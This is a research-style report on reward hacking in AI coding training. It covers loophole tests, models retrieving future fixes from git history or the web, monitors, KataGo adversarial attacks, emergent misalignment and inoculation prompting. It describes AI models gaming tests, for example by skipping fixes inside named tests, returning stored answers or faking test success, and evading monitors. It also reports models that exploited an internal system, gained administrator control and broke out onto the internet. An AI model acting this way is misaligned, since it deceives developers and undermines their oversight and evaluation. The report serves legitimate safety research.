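### Tests that accept a wrong fix

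Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined these tasks roughly as Qi and colleagues had examined GenProg's published repairs. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of bugs in Python projects, and 20 from R2E-Gym. Developers use SWE-bench Verified mostly to test models, and R2E-Gym to train them.

An attacking model received the issue, the tests that had to start passing, and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix. It then wrote up to three code changes meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. If a change passed, another model wrote a script that ran the change and the developers' fix on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted the change as an exploit only if the results differed.

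| Attacker on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is the safer measure, because a change can differ from the developers' fix on some obscure input and still be correct. The results also depend heavily on the attacker, so no single figure measures the tests alone. Of the 16 R2E-Gym tasks that gave a usable result, between two and four had an exploit.

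One blatant exploit, in an astronomy library, checked which function was calling it and skipped the fix only inside two particular tests. Another, in the web framework Django, applied security settings only to the file names that appeared in the test.

Other "exploits" turned out to be correct. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the developers' fix, 31% of its passing changes were the same as that fix. It labelled one of them "minimal true fix". The shortest way to pass the tests for a small bug may be to fix it, so an audit that counts every successful attack will overcount loopholes.

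These attackers had instructions to cheat. To see what happens without such instructions, Rajan examined attempts that developers had used to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B, having selected them because their code passed the tests. Among 873 attempts whose code differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case the issue described. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong, and the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the reviews. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a stored table.

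The corresponding figure was 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training attempts and 2.3% for a sample from a newer NVIDIA set. These rates are far below the share of wrong repairs in the 2015 GenProg audits, but no person checked the verdicts. Even a rate of a few per cent puts hundreds of wrong fixes into a large training set. Rajan eventually confirmed 324 wrong fixes among the 5,016 attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B.

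### Repairs that reject a correct fix

The obvious patch is to add a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran each one on the developers' fix before using it. The fix failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result.

Rajan examined six bad tests that a judging model had approved. Each contained an ordinary programming mistake, such as a wrong import path, a duplicated argument, or a check for the opposite of what the documentation promised. The models that wrote the tests had often understood the exploit well enough but written a test that didn't work.

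These mistakes have different effects on training. If a test can't import a module, every attempt at the task fails. Xiaomi's training system discards tasks on which all attempts get the same result, so a task like this would use computing time without training the model.

A test that requires the opposite of the documented behaviour does more harm. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, and the 15 correct ones fail the test while a wrong one passes. If training compares each reward with the group's average, here 1/16, the wrong attempt counts as +15/16 and each correct one as −1/16. If the test was a patch for an earlier exploit, training on it would teach the model a new one.

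Human-written tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them did so. *The Verification Horizon* reports that badly made tasks were much more common among those a model never solved. A developer who sees a model fail a task every time may therefore think the task is hard when its tests are wrong. The Qwen team filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. The model they trained on the remaining tasks did better on two benchmarks and about the same on a third.

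In Rajan's experiments, another model judged the repairs and often approved ones that didn't work. Running the code could settle 61 of its approvals of tests meant to block an exploit. Of these, 31 were right, 14 were for tests that rejected the reference fix, and 16 were for tests that let the exploit through. In the run with no check against the reference fix, the judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

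Rajan later required every new test to pass on the reference fix and fail on the exploit. This produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes. But a test that accepts the reference fix may still reject other correct solutions. The hacker–fixer loop guarded against this by having a model try the repaired task honestly from scratch. Xiaomi ran four attempts at each task before training and had an auditing model compare the rewards with its own assessment of which solutions were correct. This comparison could flag tests that were too strict or too lenient.

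Careful human repair also leaves loopholes. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version of this harder benchmark, repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them. It found exploits in 23. Rajan didn't run the same attack on the first version, so it's unclear how much this work helped.

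### Answers left in the repository

A model can cheat on a coding task even when the tests are sound, by finding the developers' fix. When a repository is set back to an old version, Git, the software that stores its history, keeps the later commits until somebody removes them, and a model can read them with a few commands. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching the history for the project's future code.

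The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes several versions of this problem that appeared one after another. The Qwen team first removed the branches, tags and links through which a model could reach later commits. As training went on, the model began to reconnect the repository to GitHub or download a fresh copy. The team didn't want to cut off internet access, because agents also use it to install software and read documentation. Instead, they blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why. After inspecting attempts by hand, they reported that hacking was "effectively eliminated".

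That rule is a narrow patch, because a model can also install a newer release of the package and read the fixed code there, without a link to any repository. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that was given the task of fixing pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, and that installed a later version and read its source. Other agents downloaded single files or looked up the bug's discussion page.

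By June 2026 the Qwen team had concluded that cleaning tasks in advance was not enough. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor they added, which read the whole record of each attempt and penalised suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. After each stretch of training, another model looked through recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list of suspicious steps.

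The table gives the average over three versions of SWE-bench, as a percentage of attempts:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, nothing suspicious | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed, with a suspicious step | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The total pass rate fell by nearly eight points, so someone looking only at the score would have thought the monitor had made the model worse. However, the same monitor was used both to penalise the model and to measure the result, so an attempt that used a trick missing from the list would count as clean in both columns.

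*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which OpenAI models spent more than two months exploiting an internal system for managing software. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July 2026, withdrew the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training the same models, which had already learned to exploit the system. Within days they found another way to communicate through it. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

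### Attempts in a sealed environment

Gui tested whether models still look for the answer when it is unavailable. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the programming toolkit LLVM. Gui removed all later commits, blocked the network and let the models read files but not change them. Nine models made three attempts at each task.

Nearly all the models searched for the answer on at least some tasks. They usually began by trying to solve the task themselves and turned to the repository's history when they got stuck. If that failed, some looked through Git's raw storage for deleted commits, then searched the rest of the disk for another copy of the code. At least one model searched for the answer on every task except two, which were both among the easier ones.

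While working on one Linux bug, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often set a repository back to an old version and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched for deleted commits, tried to contact the Linux project's website and looked for cached source packages. It then gave up the search and worked out a plan from the code it had.

Cleaning therefore stopped the models from getting the answer, but it didn't stop them from looking for it. Gui had no uncleaned version for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether cleaning made them look less often. Some of the searches may have been innocent. Gui's most serious category includes listing the system's installed libraries, which programmers do routinely, and none of the instructions Gui describes forbade looking for an existing fix.

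Gui believes that models learn this habit from training tasks that leak their answers. The Qwen team's results fit that explanation, because the searches became more common as training continued. But Gui didn't train any models, and a model could also have learned to look for existing fixes from the human programmers in its training data, who often do so.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, compares the same models in ordinary and sealed environments. Jain works at Cursor, which sells its own coding model. In the sealed environment, the repository had no history and the agent could reach only approved sites for installing packages. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% in the ordinary environment to 73.0% in the sealed one, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

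A model that audited the ordinary runs classified 63% of Opus's successes, or about 55 of every 100 tasks, as cases where Opus had retrieved the fix. Sealing the environment lowered Opus's score by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those 55 without looking anything up. In training, a model gets the same reward for a fix it looked up as for one it worked out, so it could learn to look things up even on tasks well within its ability.

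In Gui's test, the same Opus 4.8 made almost no suspicious searches, and Gui concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's result makes that doubtful. Gui's models had no internet access and could only propose a plan, while Jain's could use the web. Jain also found that hacking increased when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. The difference may come from the set-up rather than any improvement in Claude.

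### Xiaomi's combined measures

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a simpler approach. A test model trained on uncleaned tasks had learned to look at future commits, which the researchers tracked by counting commands such as "git log --all". They cleaned the repositories and reported that their own model showed no reward hacking.

Xiaomi did much more for the later model. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the researchers first collected cases where an earlier MiMo had cheated and wrote corrected versions in which the model recognises its mistake and returns to the task. They added these to the training data before the main reinforcement learning. They say this helped, but give no figures.

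Xiaomi also removed traces of the answer from the tasks. People who build a task apply the developers' fix to check that the tests work, which can leave behind compiled files, logs and cached copies. Xiaomi deleted these and the later commits, cut off the network, and told the model not to look for existing solutions.

Before its final, clean round, the hack agent found many leaks that the researchers' cleaning had missed and that they had never seen a model use in training. The January check, with its list of known commands, might also have missed some of them.

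During training, the researchers continued to check samples of attempts for new exploits and used what they found to improve the tasks. For many coding tasks, a grading model also compared all the attempts and set the reward to zero for any that it confirmed had relied on a leaked answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training.

A 2% rate is low, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so it would still mean around 500 hacks per step. The figure excludes hacks that the grader missed. It also excludes failed searches, and in Gui's test the smaller model in the series, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, tried the network and searched the disk while working on an FFmpeg bug. Xiaomi used all the measures together, so nobody can tell from the results which had the most effect.

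Gui cites a 2026 blog post by the evaluation company Vals AI that also gives some reason to doubt the hack agent's clean round. According to its headline, two-thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If this refers to the tasks as Xiaomi used them in training, the hack agent missed many leaks.

### Whether newer models exploit tests more often

Comparing a new model's hacking rate with an old one's can be misleading because the tasks change too. For example, the maintainers of SWE-bench have removed later commits from its repositories. A new model tested on the cleaned version might seem more honest than its predecessor did on the old one only because it couldn't look up those commits.

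Jain avoided this by running several generations of models in the same two environments. These are the scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest tested reasoning setting:

| Model | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
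| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.40 |

Opus gained almost 15 points between versions 4.6 and 4.8 in the ordinary environment but 6 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement depended on access to the web and the repository's history. The GPT models showed no such trend, so this isn't a general effect of capability.

A model's rate of cheating on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its rate on another. The difference for Opus 4.6 was small, but Rogero cites a finding by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, that Opus 4.6 tried to hack the tasks in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, another set of coding tasks. It used elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software.

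Test results for GPT-5.6 Sol also differ depending on who runs the tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate how long a task Sol can complete half the time, with length measured by the time a person needs. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

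The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find hidden strings without breaking the rules. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs. If the other two GPT models had about as many, the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

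Rogero calls the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more mixed, and other benchmarks support that. ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, found that more capable models cheated more, except among Claude models, while SpecBench found that they cheated less. Rogero also cites research in which models that behaved well on standard tasks started hacking on harder versions. Researchers could separate changes in the model from changes in the tasks by counting hacking attempts by successive versions of one model, in one sealed environment and at several levels of difficulty.

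Even then, a lower count could mean that models had become better at hiding what they do. Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that they didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour. Developers can also teach a model to hide its intentions and go on hacking by penalising it for what it writes in its visible reasoning.

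## Patching a learned policy by retraining it

Repairing a test changes which attempts earn a reward from then on, but it doesn't remove what a model already learned from the faulty test. Developers have to retrain the model to remove that, and the effect of retraining is much harder to predict than the effect of changing the code.

### A rule in code and a lesson in weights

Suppose a coding model has learned to end the program before any tests run, which its grader counts as a pass. Developers could repair the grader:

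1. They write down what should no longer pass, here any run in which some test hasn't reported a result.
2. They add this check to the grader, which applies it to every attempt.
3. Other people read the new lines and look for gaps.

The check covers only cases that meet its stated condition. It works however often the model tries to quit early, and further training doesn't weaken it. The model might still forge a test report, but anyone who reads the check can see that it doesn't cover forgery.

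Developers could also repair the model:

1. They collect attempts in which it quit early, and either penalise them or write honest versions for it to imitate.
2. Training adjusts the weights to make honest behaviour more likely in those situations.
3. They try the model on other tasks to find out what else has changed.

The last step is needed because several lessons fit the same examples. The model may have learned never to cheat on tests, or only not to quit early, or only not to quit early on tasks that look like the examples. The changed weights also affect many other behaviours, so the repair can spread further than anyone intended. Xiaomi's researchers trained MiMo-V2.6 on corrected versions of an earlier model's cheating, presumably hoping it would learn the broadest of these lessons.

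### One Go program, two repairs

Researchers have tried both kinds of repair on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacker networks to beat it. Each attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

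Here the attacker is the optimiser and people patch KataGo, so KataGo is in a position like that of a learned grader. The experiments measure how many related exploits retraining can block, but they can't show whether retraining would stop a policy from using an exploit itself.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. One attacker learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of their games. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

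Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it had already secured. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won about 46% of its games against the unpatched one.

The researchers ran the attack again on the patched program, and the attack found a different weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 95.7% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best human players. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. The attack also won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version, so the rule about passing hadn't created the weakness. The attacker played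 Go poorly in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by retraining. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The attacker did worse against each new version, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games in one test, even though KataGo was searching very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained versions. It started winning again with a slightly different ring, taking 47% of its games against KataGo at a deeper search setting.

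Unlike the rule, which stopped every form of the passing trick, the retraining stopped only one attacker. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers likewise contrast an exploit they could patch by hand with one that was hard to defend against.

They also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. A few channels in one layer responded very differently, and retraining had changed the same channels. This showed roughly where the network stored what it had learned from retraining, but only the new attack showed that what it had learned didn't cover some rings.

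### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether a more thorough defence would hold. They attacked later versions of KataGo, whose developer had kept adding ring positions as players found new ones. They also ran nine rounds of retraining. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. They also built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the old network design had caused the weakness.

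The table shows how often new attacks beat each defended program. A search step is one visit to a position in KataGo's search. With 64 steps per move, KataGo can play at a superhuman level, while the vision transformer needed about 32,768 to match top human players.

| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
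| Retraining, May 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retraining, December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retraining, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Retraining, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring from the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Altered ring | 65,536 | 78% |

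Every defence failed against a new attack, and all but one of the new attacks used a ring. KataGo didn't learn the danger of rings from thousands of examples, although a person can explain it to a beginner in a few minutes. The rows don't measure progress, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo searched to different depths.

Over the nine rounds, each new KataGo did quickly learn to win over 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on, and it also beat all the earlier attackers. Deeper search also made KataGo harder to attack. The separate attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. Within the rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. However, the last attacker still needed only 26% of the total computing power used to train the final KataGo.

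Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a program that nobody can exploit. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer explains why the collection would have to be so large. A ring of stones can be big or small, and solid or loosely connected. The stones inside it may be safe, doomed or undecided, and the ring may or may not be racing to capture another group. These features combine into an enormous number of cases. They rarely come up in ordinary training games, and an attacker needs only one that the network hasn't learned.

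The owners of the vase-breaking robot had the same trouble with their list of colours, but they could read it. Nobody could tell from KataGo's weights which rings it hadn't learned, so researchers and players had to find them by playing against it.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions for these positions don't change when that rule changes. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely in normal games that the network learned to ignore it even when it applies.

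### Many edits to one network

Retraining can also undo earlier repairs. KataGo kept its earlier defences through the nine rounds because its training data still included games against the earlier attackers. Research on *model editing* shows what can go wrong without such data. Model editing changes individual facts in a trained network, such as who holds a certain office, by slightly adjusting its weights.

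*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited the same language model many times in a row. The model gradually forgot earlier edits, then suddenly lost the ability to recall any edited facts, do other tasks or take new edits. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that even a few edits could make a model collapse.

*VLKEB* (2024) reports that models that handle both images and text failed after repeated edits with a method called MEND. One began to produce invalid numbers after about 14 edits, another after about 20 and a third after 50. MEND learns how to make its edits from the original network, but each edit moves the weights further from that original, until MEND's adjustments no longer suit the network.

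Newer models have the same problem. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 edits with every method. By 250 edits, accuracy with two of the methods had fallen to nearly zero on both versions of Qwen3-VL. With three of the methods, the final network did much better on recent edits than on early ones, which suggests it had forgotten the early ones. With a fourth, it did equally badly on both, probably because the edits interfered with one another.

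The number of edits a network can take depends heavily on the editing method. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage to the structure of the network's weight matrices. A matrix amplifies some input patterns far more than others, and a model's general abilities depend mostly on the patterns it amplifies most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt those patterns. The paper's method leaves the part of each matrix that amplifies them alone, and it preserved much of the models' general ability through as many as 20,000 edits.

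We can't infer from these figures how many exploits a developer could train out of a model. Editing a fact is much cruder than reinforcement learning on thousands of varied tasks, and developers can mix old examples into each new round of training. But they do need to recheck old repairs after each new one, because later training can undo them, while a line in a grader stays until somebody deletes it.

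### Closing the loophole before or after the model finds it

If developers close a loophole after training starts, rather than before, the model may already have learned something that it can use elsewhere. After OpenAI patched its internal system and kept training the same models, the models found another way to communicate within days.

Experiments have measured how far hacking spreads beyond the exploits a model was trained on. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some of these exploits also used the others more often, but Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked them to hack. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a model that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want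 to hear. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although training had not rewarded this.

In an earlier experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training away mild hacking also removes more serious kinds. They trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game, at first through flattery. After this training, the models rewrote the code that computed their own reward in well under 1% of trials, though they had never been trained to do so. Retraining a model not to game the early tasks, without correcting the tampering itself, made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

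In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training and gave the model information about how to hack them. Once the model had learned to hack, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

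It is still unclear why this happens. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied it in models trained on harmful examples. They could get a model to misbehave only in the narrow way the examples showed, but they had to add a penalty to training. Without the penalty, the model became generally malicious, a solution that was more stable and fitted the examples more efficiently. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict that the behaviour would spread.

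### Later attempts to reproduce the spread

Results from other models are mixed. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that described two ways to cheat. The model could end the program before the tests ran, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was doing so nearly every time by the end.

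The researchers then put the models in scenarios unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, a model working for a trading firm could frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to hack, but stayed low in runs where the model never learned to hack. It also stayed low in models trained on a version of the same problems with every loophole closed, which is good evidence for repairing loopholes early.

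Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) got a different result in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to hack, and they also tried more hacks on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. But the models' scores on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study barely changed with training and stayed close to zero.

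Yudelson and Ivanov also describe AISI's attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. It reliably produced hacking but only sometimes broader misbehaviour. A commenter on their post says several other attempts failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

Both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples, so immunity alone doesn't explain the difference. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their training taught the models a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They also didn't tell the models about hacking beforehand. Documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait that goes with malice. If so, what a model has read about an exploit may affect what it learns from using that exploit.

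Partway through training, they also tried a prompt as a patch, telling the model never to hack under any circumstances. Hacking dropped for a while and then recovered, since it still earned more reward. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found no mention of the instruction.

### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

A stranger remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove the request afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might learn to cheat on software tests. During training, developers prompt it to write the expected answers directly into its code.

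Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) suggests why this might work. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. After training, without that instruction, the model wrote in capitals but in English. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Similarly, if the prompt permits hacking, a model that hacks is following instructions, so training needn't turn it into one that cheats against its developers' wishes.

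In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, this prevented the wider misbehaviour more reliably than their other remedies. Jose and Stastny found the same with Llama. They told the model in its prompt that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to hack, but it scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked.

Inoculation can also stop the hacking itself once the prompt is removed. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models exploited a loophole on nearly every attempt while the prompt included a sentence hinting that this would work, but almost stopped when the sentence was removed. The loophole remained, so the repair depended entirely on the change of prompt.

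There are several reasons for caution:

- Jose and Stastny report that the AISI researchers found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models.
- Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, show that some of the apparent benefit comes simply from using different prompts in training and testing. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompt to reduce this effect, wanted behaviour carried over better, but so did unwanted behaviour.
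- Jose's earlier post, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, asks whether a general prompt such as "please reward hack whenever you can" is enough. Jose and Stastny say it found that complex traits need specific prompts. Developers would then have to know roughly what they were inoculating against, which is also the main difficulty with patches.

Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could inoculate a model in advance, without controlling the prompts in its later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find vulnerabilities. In direct tests, the model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, and approved of its own hacks. But after reinforcement learning on the faulty coding problems, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on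 the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

The documents may have strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break. A developer who had only questioned the model would have thought the repair had worked.

### Repairs that depend on the question

A retrained model can also pass a test because the test doesn't resemble the situations in which it learned to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, some of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The models gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when GPT-4o, trained on a set in which a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, was asked what to do about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned,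 compared with none when the question was about a road trip.

The effect was larger with code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of code with hidden security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, 25% were misaligned.

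They also tried to repair the models by training them on good conversations after the flawed code. After up to 10,000 good examples, models could give acceptable answers to the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt looked like a coding task. MacDiarmid and colleagues had similarly found that, after additional safety training with human feedback, one of their models behaved well in some contexts but remained misaligned in others.

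Inoculation also left gaps of this kind. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt could set off misbehaviour, even if the two prompts had opposite meanings. The problem was smaller but remained when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Those conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, which the researchers didn't test directly.

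Any exceptions in a code patch are written in the code, but those in a retrained model may depend on details that nobody thought to vary, such as whether a question mentions fish. Tests of the repair therefore have to include prompts that resemble the original training, as well as the standard safety questions.

### Corrections that reach exploits nobody listed

The best argument for retraining is that correcting one behavior can also fix others the developers didn't address. A rule against quitting early will never stop a program from copying stored answers, but a model that has learned from a few examples to solve problems honestly might stop doing both.

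Retraining a policy against one kind of reward hacking can reduce other kinds to some extent. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* describes a method in which one model learns to hack and another, the Auditor, learns to detect the hacks. Trained only on cases of sycophancy, the method still lowered the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 61.3% to 48.2%. A code patch for sycophancy could not have done that, though nearly half the attempts were still hacks.

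How far a correction spreads seems to depend on how similar the exploits are. An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognised answers padded to look better fairly well, and one trained on padding did the same for sycophancy. Given one hack and one honest answer, they picked out the hack about three-quarters of the time. When either the training or the test involved coding hacks, accuracy fell to between 55% and 62%, not much better than guessing.

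Correcting some exploits can push a model towards those the correction misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this with monitors that could detect only some kinds of hack. In one task, a model could earn undeserved reward on questions about colour by adding emphatic words. The monitor recognised all of them except "indeed". When the researchers penalised the hacks it detected, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. When they instead discarded the detected hacks from training, the model again switched to kinds that the monitor missed.

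These results probably differ because of what still earned reward. A penalty lowers the reward for detected hacks, but if an undetected hack scores better than honest work, training will still favour it. Similarly, SocioHack's model kept its skill at finding loopholes when the researchers banned individual plans. A correction is more likely to spread if honest work is the next best way to score well, which is also why patches lasted in the evolved systems.

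Gradient routing is meant to get the wider spread without a monitor that catches everything. During training, it directs what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of added weights, which the researchers remove before using the model. The undetected kinds of hack didn't emerge in training, and they were no more common in the finished model than before. The removed weights seem to have absorbed something that different hacks share, and in some cases this carried over to other kinds of hacking in other environments. When only half the prompts had a loophole, the method did as well as inoculation prompting and better than everything else the researchers tried.
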